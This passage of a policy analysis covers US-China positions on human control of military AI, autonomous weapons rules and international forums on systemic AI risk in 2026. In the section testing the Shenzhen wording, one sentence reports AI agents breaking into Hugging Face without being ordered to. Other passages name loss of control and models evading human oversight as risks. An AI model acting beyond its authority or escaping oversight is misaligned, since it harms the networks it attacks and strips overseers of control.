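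China's reasons are less clear, though RSIS reports that they resembled those of the other nuclear states. China probably objected in part to the request to publish national policies, because it firmly resists common standards of nuclear transparency.

The Lima statement covers one of the six steps of nuclear command and the resolution covers all six, so the votes do not show that either country has abandoned the statement. They do suggest that neither wants other countries asking about the other five steps. Egypt's delegate regretted that Mexico had given up much of the text's ambition in order to win over the nuclear states, which "still elected to turn their back".

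Relations between the two countries over nuclear weapons were also worsening. Shortly before he met Xi in Busan, Trump ordered the Pentagon to resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with China and Russia. Four days later the American delegate at the UN accused China of the largest nuclear build-up since the end of the Cold War.

In February 2026 both governments declined to join a declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Trump and Xi do not appear to have repeated the Lima sentence at any of their three meetings that year. After Shenzhen, Bessent reported an understanding that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, which would presumably cover a nuclear strike. But involvement is a weaker requirement than control, because a person who only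 passes on an order is involved without controlling the decision.

At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control and warned against building AI into nuclear command. The United States, China and the seven other nuclear-armed countries had boycotted the conference, according to WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report.

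## Human involvement in other military decisions

In Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump and Xi may have extended the idea behind the Lima statement from nuclear weapons to other military decisions. The main evidence is a television interview Bessent gave the next day. He did not make clear which decisions the presidents had in mind, or how much a person must do to count as involved.

### Three versions in one interview

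Bessent told CNBC that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", AsiaOne reported. Later in the interview he mentioned only major operations, which he said should not be launched without a human being involved.

Human involvement could be required in "any military decisions", only in "major military actions", or only in launching operations. Suppose a navy sends ten armed drone boats to guard a harbour, and one of them sinks a small approaching vessel without human approval. This would break a rule about "any military decisions". It would probably not break a rule about "major military actions", because sinking one small vessel is not a major action. A rule about launching operations would not apply, because an officer launched the patrol.

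It may be unfair to read television remarks this closely, but officers cannot follow an understanding until someone writes it down. The Reuters report carried by AsiaOne also mentions "other safeguards" without naming any. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

American diplomats gave Bessent some support at a weapons conference in Geneva that same week, where they said that Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian report. So the subject probably came up, but that doesn't show that the two leaders agreed on it.

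Taken literally, Xi's call for human control of AI, as Xinhua reported it, is stricter than anything Bessent described, because it covers every use of AI and requires control rather than involvement. It is also so general that a Chinese official could deny that it had anything to do with weapons. Xi may well have accepted what Bessent reported, since, like the Lima statement, it would have required him to give up little.

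### In the loop, on the loop

Specialists describe a person's role in an attack by where that person fits in a "loop" of finding a target, deciding to attack it and striking it. With a human in the loop, a weapon cannot attack until a person has selected or approved the target. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it.

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) roughly equates "in the loop" with what the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with what it calls operator-supervised ones. A fully autonomous weapon needs no human approval or supervision once switched on. Russia may already have one, the V2U drone. Ukrainian intelligence reported that Russian forces deployed it in February 2025, and it can reportedly find and attack targets after losing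 radio contact.

The same machine can move between these categories. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision to attack, which puts a human in the loop. The drone could apparently do more by itself than its users allow. This makes any agreement on human involvement very hard to verify, because an inspector who took the drone apart would learn what it could do but not what orders its operators had. An army could also change the procedure between flights.

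American policy requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and does not use the phrase "in the loop". The Pentagon has never defined "appropriate levels", and the Arms Control Association noted that the 2023 revision of the policy again left the phrase unexplained. American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of judgment depends on the circumstances.

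That argument is reasonable, since a crew defending a warship from missiles may exercise enough judgment by deciding when to switch on an automatic gun, while an officer planning to bomb a house should study the house. But a government can call almost any arrangement "appropriate", and a rival has no standard by which to object. "Meaningful human control", the phrase that most supporters of a treaty prefer, sounds more demanding but is just as ambiguous, according to Just Security.

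### What American policy requires

The Pentagon directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which dates from 2012, mainly requires high-level approval for autonomous weapons. It does not ban them or require a human in the loop. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. They must also review an approved weapon again if its algorithms, missions or targets change substantially. Operator-supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks are exempt.

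The deputy defence secretary can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need". In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Breaking Defense (2023) suggested that either no proposed weapon had been both autonomous and lethal enough to need a review, or every such weapon had received a waiver. According to AGORA's summary of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, the Pentagon must now notify Congress within 30 days of issuing a waiver, describing the weapon, the reasons for the waiver and its expected duration.

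Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive again and required a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Annual reviews would help the rules keep up with the technology, but they would also let the administration loosen the rules every year. A promise to China based on the directive could therefore change whenever the directive does.

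Other decisions in 2026 suggest that the Pentagon wants fewer restrictions. It adopted a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. When Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance, the Pentagon took "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that Trump's 2025 National Security Strategy had already promised that America would dominate autonomous weapons.

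On 30 September Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the armed forces' twelfth combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that within two weeks of the Shenzhen meeting, the Pentagon had set near-term deadlines for establishing the command. Neither step breaks the understanding that Bessent described, because the command's officers could still decide when to launch its weapons. But Chinese planners will probably pay more attention to the new command than to the interview.

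Some senators want to make human judgment a legal requirement, but the provision in the Senate's defence bill does not explain what that judgment would involve, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The bill would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress.

The main American diplomatic text on military AI is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the Biden administration drafted in 2023. More than 50 governments have endorsed it, but China has not. The endorsing governments say they will follow the laws of war, test their systems, train the people who use them, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and be able to switch off a system that does not behave as intended. The declaration is not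 binding and does not require a person to approve each target. An early version included the Western promise on human control of nuclear weapons, but the United States left it out of the final text.

### China's five features

China set out its position in a working paper that it submitted to the Geneva weapons talks in 2022. The paper divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has five features:

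1. It carries enough explosive or other means to kill.
2. No human intervenes or exercises control at any point in its mission.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills and injures regardless of conditions, situations or targets.
5. It learns by itself from its surroundings, and its abilities grow beyond what people expected.

On the usual reading, a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five, so a weapon that lacks any one falls outside the definition. The Harpy, an Israeli drone from the early 1990s, lacks two. It circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into the radar and explodes. No person chooses the particular radar, so Just Security considers the Harpy arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. But it attacks only radars, so it does not kill regardless of target, and its software does not learn. China bought Harpy drones in the 1990s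 and could keep them even if it signed a ban based on its own definition.

A designer could also avoid the definition by adding a stop button. A drone that hunted soldiers by their body heat would be acceptable on this reading if its operator could call it back, even if the enemy would probably jam the signal within minutes.

A weapon with all five features would be useless to most commanders, since it might attack their own troops and they could not stop it. China has therefore proposed to ban weapons that hardly anyone wants to build. In 2018 its diplomats also supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on developing them, which would have left China free to keep such weapons ready.

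The 2022 paper's description of acceptable weapons is more useful. These weapons may be highly autonomous, but they must remain under human control, comply with the laws of war, and allow people to suspend them at any time. A strict reading would rule out a drone that kept searching for targets after losing its radio link. The Pentagon could approve such a drone after a senior review. It is unclear whether the Chinese armed forces follow the paper's standard. They have published no equivalent of Directive 3000.09, so foreigners can compare American military rules only with China's diplomatic statements.

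### Summits, votes and Geneva

The two governments have rarely taken the same position on military AI in international meetings. They did at the first military AI summit, in The Hague, and at the third, in A Coruña, Spain, where both stayed out.

| Date | Decision | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Call to action at The Hague summit | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| November 2023 | US-led Political Declaration | Led | Did not endorse |
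| December 2023 | UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons | Voted for | Abstained |
| September 2024 | Blueprint for action at the Seoul summit | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| December 2025 | UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons | Voted against | Abstained |
| February 2026 | Declaration at the A Coruña summit | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| November 2026 | Proposed treaty negotiations at the Geneva review conference | Opposed binding rules | Supported or was willing to accept a new protocol |

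American policy changed much more than Chinese policy. The United States supported voluntary principles under Biden and tried to persuade others to accept them, but under Trump it has rejected even some non-binding texts. China accepted the mild text at The Hague but has since avoided the more specific ones. In A Coruña only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, according to BTW Media, even though its principles were non-binding. The American and Chinese refusals probably made other governments more hesitant, as Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* argues.

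The longest negotiations have taken place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols ban or restrict weapons such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one government can block a decision. At the review conference in December 2021, they agreed only to keep talking about autonomous weapons, as Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate 'killer robots'* (2021) reported.

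Supporters of a treaty hoped for a better result in November 2026. A group of 50 states wanted experts to meet for 25 days in 2027 and produce a draft protocol that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding agreement.

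Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened. By Thursday evening, diplomats had bracketed its main parts as disputed. On Friday they considered a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. Around two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text no longer specified that the instrument would be binding, but it still called on states to "negotiate" one with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone. The experts now have until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument, and governments will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

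Reports differ on how much to blame the United States. Løvold and Jurist blame both Russia and the United States. Bot Mutiny reports that diplomats told the Guardian Russia was deliberately wasting time while the Americans looked for a compromise. Both accounts may be right. The United States wanted a non-binding result, and its diplomats could help with the wording without risking a treaty as long as Russia would not accept one.

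China's willingness to accept a protocol also means somewhat less than it appears to, because Russia's opposition made it unlikely that Beijing would have to sign anything, and a protocol based on the five features would have allowed nearly every weapon China might want. Other countries also supported a protocol more readily than binding rules. France and Germany belonged to the group of 50, but by the end of the conference both reportedly preferred a non-binding agreement.

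In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi discussed human control of military AI in the same week that their diplomats took different sides on it in Geneva. The two events can be reconciled because the Trump administration dislikes rules that other countries help to write and enforce, and an understanding with Xi created no such rules. American diplomats could cite the conversation as evidence of progress while resisting a treaty.

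### Four tests of the Shenzhen wording

Full human control is least practical in missile defence. American and Chinese warships carry guns that can track and shoot at incoming missiles automatically, because a supersonic missile flying just above the water may appear less than a minute before it hits. Neither navy is likely to give these guns up, so if a human must be involved in "any military decisions", the crew's choice to turn on automatic mode has to count as involvement. This reading is sensible because the gun fires only at fast objects approaching the ship, and the crew can switch it off.

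Even so, a crew cannot prevent every mistake. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. People were operating the system in both cases, but it had misidentified the aircraft as a missile.

A drone swarm over the Taiwan Strait would be harder to judge. Suppose China invades and an American officer sends 500 drones against a group of landing ships that an aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. The ships scatter before the drones arrive, and Chinese jamming cuts the radio links. The drones then search for individual ships. An officer launched the operation, which satisfies Bessent's narrowest wording, but nobody chose the ships that the drones hit, and some could be civilian ferries.

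Just Security raises the same problem with a formation of tanks. Under the Pentagon's definitions, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, but it is unclear whether a group that has scattered still counts. The officer could keep more control by giving a narrower order before launch, such as one that let the drones attack only large ships within a certain area for half an hour. The drones might still hit a ferry, but the officer could foresee that danger.

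The word "military" leaves another gap in this case. If China used its coast guard to stop ships on their way to Taiwan, Beijing could call the operation law enforcement and argue that the understanding did not apply.

An AI agent ordered to shut down the computers at a naval port might spread to a hospital on the same network. The officer who gave the order would have been involved, but would not have chosen the hospital. Directive 3000.09 excludes cyber capabilities, and China's definition covers only weapons that carry the means to kill. The Shenzhen understanding might therefore cover a case that both countries' weapons rules leave out, if the governments count such a cyberattack as a major military action. That is hard to know in advance, because a cyberattack may look minor until it spreads.

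An agent could also start an attack that nobody ordered, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. If a military agent did this to a Chinese network, the United States would have broken the understanding without any official deciding to. A quick warning through the incident channel would then help more than an argument about who was involved.

An officer approving hundreds of targets an hour is formally in the loop, since no strike happens without a person's consent. According to investigative reports cited by the Guardian, the US military is aiming for 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. An officer who handled 300 of them would have 12 seconds for each, long enough to check that a picture matches a set of coordinates but not to find out who lives in the building. If 20 officers shared all 1,000 equally, each would have 72 seconds per target, which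 is still very little for a decision that may kill a family, but six times as long.

This officer would satisfy every version of Bessent's wording, yet might exercise less judgment than a warship's crew who watch an automatic gun without approving each shot. Many weapons rules also do not cover such software, because the AI proposes targets but does not fire. CSIS suggests treating the whole process, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system.

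Both governments have already endorsed some common language on this problem in the Hague call to action, which asks for human oversight of military AI and acknowledges that people have limited time and capacity to provide it. They could build on it by agreeing to give each officer a minimum time per target, or to record how often officers reject the computer's suggestions. Neither could easily check the other's records, but each would have an interest in keeping its own, because striking the wrong targets wastes weapons as well as lives.

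In most of these cases an officer could comply by giving the first order. The Shenzhen wording clearly forbids only a machine starting a major attack without an order. This narrow rule is still worth having because it covers the mistake most likely to start a war, but it does little to regulate how AI would fight in a war that people had started.

### The military case against limits

Commanders who oppose limits on autonomy usually cite speed and jamming first. A force that waits for human approval may lose to one that does not, and a drone that needs a radio link is useless once the enemy jams it. Advocates of autonomy also argue that machines do not panic, get tired or take revenge, so they may sometimes kill fewer civilians than frightened soldiers would.

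The argument about speed is convincing for missile defence but much weaker for attacks on buildings, which officers often plan hours or days ahead. Many participants at UN talks on military AI in 2026 also warned that faster decisions make accidental escalation and unnecessary civilian deaths more likely (Arms Control Association, 2026). The argument about jamming is stronger. Operators in Ukraine have already used drones that can complete an attack after losing contact, and a rule against this would put the side that obeyed it at a disadvantage. As for protecting civilians, a machine that identifies tanks well in tests may mistake a tractor under a tarpaulin for a tank, and every copy would make the same mistake.

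Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, called the underlying problem a "prisoner's dilemma". Each country would be safer if all accepted limits, but each fears that it will be the only one to keep them. This is a reason to seek mutual limits rather than have none, but a requirement for human approval would be hard to check because an observer watching a drone attack cannot tell whether a person approved the target. If the United States and China want limits they can check, they may do better to restrict things they can see, such as how close armed drones come to each other's ships in peacetime.

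The United States and Russia also argue that existing law is enough. The laws of war already require armed forces to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid excessive civilian deaths, whatever weapon they use. But those laws depend on someone being responsible. If the swarm in the Taiwan Strait sank a passenger ferry, it would be unclear whether a court could hold the officer responsible for a target the officer had never seen.

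### The humanitarian case for a treaty

Supporters of a treaty object to the risk of error, and they also think a person should take moral responsibility for a decision to kill. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who wrote some of the provisions in the Senate bill, told NOTUS, "Lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm." The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably and to restrict the others. During the Geneva conference, it warned in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) that governments "must act now" to preserve meaningful human control.

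The practical reason for urgency is that governments find it easier to give up a weapon before their armies depend on it. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that, according to activists, in a few places armed forces have already used drones that can strike independently, but the weapons are not yet widespread. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on earlier weapons treaties, said that states could negotiate a treaty within 15 months, and dismissed an American proposal to spend five years settling a mandate.

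Sceptics reply that a quick treaty would leave out the countries that matter most. The United States, China and Russia never joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and five of its European members left after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The mine treaty still reduced production and trade, even in some countries that did not sign it. But governments can recognize, count and destroy mines, whereas much of what makes a drone autonomous is software.

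Treaty supporters could move the negotiations to the UN General Assembly, where no single government has a veto. Talks on autonomous weapons had already spread from Geneva to New York in 2025, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026). A majority there could adopt a definition of autonomous weapons that is stricter than China's and clearer than the Pentagon's. Neither country would have to accept it, but American and Chinese companies might find it harder to sell autonomous weapons to countries that did.

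In Beijing in July 2026, Robin Geiss, director of the UN's disarmament research institute, called a global convention on military AI unrealistic for now. He added that countries broadly agreed on some principles, including human control over the use of force, the South China Morning Post reported. Agreement on that principle has been easy because governments can still decide for themselves what control means. A treaty would have to settle whether an officer with 12 seconds per target is in control, and the United States and China have not yet stated a common view on that question.

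## International forums on systemic risk

The United States and China have endorsed the same text more often in meetings on civilian AI than in those on weapons. A government can sign most of the civilian texts without changing its plans. The Bletchley Declaration of 2023 also requires little, but in it both governments named specific dangers, and it led to a report that scientists still update.

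### Four dangers under one name

Officials apply the term "systemic risk" to at least four dangers, each of which needs a different response.

Developers lose control of an AI system when it pursues something they do not want and they cannot reliably stop it. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, read members of parliament a letter from the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. The institute wrote that companies now use AI to build their next models, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). It believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee them.

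An attack on finance or infrastructure does not require such a failure, because criminals can use an AI system that does what they tell it. The harm becomes systemic when many institutions depend on the same software. If 50 banks run a payment program with the same flaw, an attacker who finds it could stop payments at all of them in one morning. Healthy banks would then run short of the money the others owed them. Burnham told MPs that Britain's cyber security centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

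AI could also help people with little training make a biological weapon. An outbreak would cross borders no matter which country's model helped cause it, so each government has a direct interest in the other's safeguards.

Broad social disruption, such as mass unemployment or a flood of convincing fake news, is the hardest of the four to cover in an agreement because there is no single incident to report and often no culprit. The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, used "systemic risks" mainly for this group, including job losses and dependence on a few large companies. Two documents that warn of systemic risk may therefore be about different dangers.

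Both governments have named loss of control, cyberattacks and biological weapons as AI risks. According to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026), Treasury Secretary Bessent said future talks with China could cover how to respond if AI agents escape control, or if non-state groups gain the means to mount cyberattacks or make biological weapons. China's September 2025 safety framework covers loss of control and biological misuse.

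The United States and China agree much less about social disruption. Chinese regulators treat false or politically destabilizing content as a danger in itself, while the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing references to misinformation from the government's guidance on AI risk. Both governments worry about jobs, but they mostly write about training workers in international texts.

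### Bletchley and the scientists' report

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England on 1 November 2023. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They were particularly concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology, disinformation and "unintended issues of control". No other text endorsed by both the United States and China covers control, cyberattacks and biology together.

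The declaration has little force. The governments promised to study the risks together and to develop their own policies, which could differ, but they did not promise to test or delay any model.

China was also missing from the summit's most practical result, a plan to test advanced models before and after release. A smaller group of governments, including the United States and Britain, agreed on the plan with leading companies on the second day, the day after China endorsed the general warning.

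The British hosts asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, to lead a report on what scientists know about advanced AI. His team published an interim version in May 2024, a full one in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026. About 30 governments, including China's, have nominated experts to advise on it. The Trump administration reportedly declined to back the second edition.

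The report gives officials a common account of the evidence, including where experts disagree. The American and Chinese negotiators could use this account when they define a serious incident. The report does not recommend policies or oblige governments to act.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers made a first attempt to say when an AI model poses a severe risk. Their examples included a model that gave substantial help with chemical or biological weapons and one that could evade human oversight. China had already accepted that such dangers exist and took part in the ministers' session, but it is not listed among the 27 countries that endorsed the statement with the EU.

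### The network of safety institutes

The countries that had discussed testing at Bletchley set up a more permanent international network without China. It linked their AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test models or study how to test them. The United States hosted the network's first meeting in November 2024. The members were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU.

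In an early exercise, several institutes ran the same tests on the same model and found that small differences in procedure could change the results. Two governments that want to compare test scores have to do this tedious work first. The Trump administration kept the American institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the network later dropped "safety" from its own name. The work has continued, which suggests that the administration objects more to the language of safety than to testing.

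In February 2025 a group of Chinese laboratories and universities launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the foreign institutes. It has not joined the network. Keeping it out is defensible because some tests reveal how to get dangerous abilities out of a model, and the members share more intelligence with one another than with China. But any agreement the members reach on how to test for biological misuse would then leave out China, which releases most of the strongest open models.

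The G7, a group of rich democracies, discussed sharing information about AI incidents under France's presidency in 2026, and France brought in India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. China was also absent here, although the United States was about to propose an incident line to Beijing.

### Two resolutions at the United Nations

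The two governments cooperated best at the UN in 2024. On 21 March the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI without a vote and with China's support. On 1 July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries to build and use AI, also without a vote and with American support. Neither resolution is legally binding or covers military AI.

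Each resolution reflects its sponsor's priorities. The American resolution encourages countries to test AI systems before release and to let outsiders report flaws, and it calls on governments to protect human rights. The Chinese resolution calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", which Chinese diplomats could quote against American chip controls. Each side could accept the other's text because neither resolution required a change in policy, and both American chip controls and Chinese censorship stayed in place.

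The resolutions had modest results. China used its resolution to start a group of countries that support AI training and assistance for poorer states. The American resolution gave later UN negotiators some agreed language on safety. But neither mentions biological weapons or the loss of human control, so the General Assembly's broadest agreement on AI omits much of what alarmed participants at Bletchley.

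### Paris and New Delhi

The next two AI summits focused even less on catastrophic risk. At Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit against paralysing the technology with regulation (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*). Britain refused partly because it thought the statement did not deal well enough with national security.

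A year later, in New Delhi, the United States and China both endorsed the summit's declaration, along with more than 80 other countries and organizations. The declaration includes a short passage on secure and trustworthy AI, but most of it concerns access, economic growth and voluntary projects, such as a shared collection of useful AI applications. Michael Kratsios of the White House, who led the American delegation, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. Endorsing the declaration didn't contradict that position, because the declaration didn't set up any governance.

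### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two standing bodies on AI. One is a panel of 40 scientists who write an annual report on the effects of AI. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a recurring meeting open to every UN member. The dialogue has no power to make rules. According to the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, governments use it to exchange good practices and build common approaches.

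The Assembly created both without a vote. In February 2026, the United States asked members to reject the panel's scientists, but the Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against them, while China and most American allies voted in favour. An American diplomat argued that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate. Two of the 40 scientists are American and two are Chinese.

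The vote took place in the same month as the New Delhi summit. Neither the panel nor the New Delhi declaration binds any government, but the panel is a standing UN body, and the United States seems to object to the institution more than to anything it has written.

The scientists presented their first annual report in Geneva on 6 July 2026, according to the programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The dialogue held its first session there on 6 and 7 July. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. More than 60 ministers attended. Brookings describes the dialogue as the first AI forum in which all 193 UN members sat at the same table. All 193 were invited, but not all attended.

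The diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia who chaired the session later published their own summary, which governments did not negotiate. CADE's list of recurring themes includes unequal access to AI, human rights, child protection and international cooperation, but not loss of control or biological weapons.

This emphasis is understandable. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) notes that advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities remain concentrated mainly in the United States and China. A health minister from a country without a large data centre has more reason to ask for access than to debate how to contain a model that only a few companies can train. But this emphasis means that the forum with the widest membership spends much of its time on issues other than the dangers Washington and Beijing have both named.

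### China's proposed organization

Chinese leaders also want a new body outside the UN system. In Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and Chinese officials suggested basing it there. Xi repeated the proposal that autumn at the APEC summit in South Korea, according to Business Recorder (2025). In July 2026 he gave the keynote speech at the annual AI conference in Shanghai. The president of Kazakhstan and the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand attended, according to the chair's statement from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026).

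The organization is supposed to help countries coordinate their rules and technical standards and to share the benefits of AI with poorer countries. Developing countries might gain from that, since American companies charge for access to their best models and the US government restricts the most capable ones. Critics can reply that a body based in Shanghai would help Chinese companies set standards and win customers. Both may be true, since institutions founded by large countries often benefit the founder as well as other members.

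The proposal is also hard to reconcile with China's demand that the UN be at the centre of AI governance. Chinese officials can say that the new organization would support the UN, but China would have more influence over a body it had founded. The United States has shown no sign of wanting to join. If the plan succeeds, Washington and Beijing may each belong to a group that tests models or sets standards without the other.

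### APEC in Shenzhen

Both countries belong to APEC, which decides by consensus, so its texts show what both can accept. China, the 2026 host, proposed a statement that paired wider use of AI with safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *China's APEC AI Proposal Puts Safety and Digital Access on Summit Agenda* (2026). Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired the senior officials' meetings, said on 17 November that members had reached "an important consensus" on AI (AsiaOne, *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*, 2026).

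Two days later, the leaders' joint text, the Shenzhen Outlook (APEC, 2026), mentioned AI only in the title of the APEC AI Initiative for 2026–2030, which leaders had adopted earlier in South Korea. The leaders promised "responsible approaches" to "digital and emerging technologies" and encouraged members to deal with their deliberate misuse. They also described APEC's principles as voluntary and non-binding.

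The change is noticeable because APEC's ministers had written about AI freely in July. They adopted a statement on digital and AI technologies in Chengdu, according to Xinhua's *APEC ministerial meeting adopts Chengdu Statement on digital technologies, AI* (2026). A day later, a high-level forum included secure development among its priorities for AI (APEC, 2026). Members may have chosen "emerging technologies" in November to avoid deciding between Washington's new term, "super intelligence", and Beijing's "AI". They may also have disagreed about the substance. Either way, a text that does not name AI is a weak basis for cooperation on its dangers.

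Trump and Xi disagreed less in Shenzhen than their remarks suggest. Reports differ on whether Trump rejected "robust" or "globalist" regulation, but according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), he opposed global rules that could control or stifle the technology. At their bilateral meeting, Xi asked the two governments to coordinate against security risks. Trump had already accepted some coordination by agreeing to the incident line and the regular talks. His opposition to global rules conflicts with Xi's call at the Shanghai conference in July for shared governance rules and technical standards for many countries.

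### Who endorsed what

The table covers the main civilian texts and decisions. When a body decided without a vote, a government may have had reservations that the result does not show.

| Date | Text or decision | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| March 2024 | UN resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Led | Supported |
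| May 2024 | Seoul ministers' statement on AI safety | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| July 2024 | UN resolution on AI capacity-building | Supported | Led |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| August 2025 | UN resolution creating the panel and dialogue | Adopted without a vote | Adopted without a vote |
| November 2025 | APEC AI Initiative | Joined consensus | Joined consensus |
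| February 2026 | Appointment of the UN panel | Voted against | Voted for |
| February 2026 | New Delhi declaration | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| September 2026 | G20 innovation ministers' statement | Endorsed | Endorsed, according to the US hosts |
| November 2026 | APEC Shenzhen Outlook | Joined consensus | Joined consensus |

Both governments sign broad, non-binding texts. When they disagree, it is usually over who will run the process. The Trump administration resists giving a central role to the UN, where China has the support of many developing countries. American companies would also have the most to lose from any rules. Beijing resists groups that it did not help form, such as the network of AI safety institutes, because it would have to follow standards its rivals wrote.

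An older example supports this account of China's behaviour. In 2019 the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries that does not include China, adopted principles for AI. A month later the G20, a group of the largest economies that does include China, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's text, with mostly the same wording. Both China and Trump's first administration accepted them.

The Seoul summit fits this pattern less well, because China attended but did not endorse the ministers' statement. It may have disliked the specific risk thresholds, or the references to a network it had not been invited to join. On military AI, China similarly accepted a mild text in The Hague and later declined a more detailed one.

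The two governments also do not sign every harmless statement. The Paris statement would have placed almost no burden on the United States, and Vance still refused it. An American signature on a vague text is therefore a little informative, mainly as evidence that the text did not conflict with the administration's views on regulation. It is much weaker evidence of whether the administration will act on the risks the text mentions.

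### The G20, from Chapel Hill to Miami

The United States has used its G20 presidency in 2026 to write its position into texts that China accepts. Before technology ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 September, a White House official said that Washington would ask members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Stan points out that such a request could stop rules before anyone had proposed them. Canada had signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation and public safety.

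The American hosts got most of what they wanted from the G20 ministers' statement. The ministers called on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies", while allowing for international discussions, and created no new AI body. They used the words "secure" and "trustworthy" throughout, probably as a concession to governments that wanted more on safety, but did not mention catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

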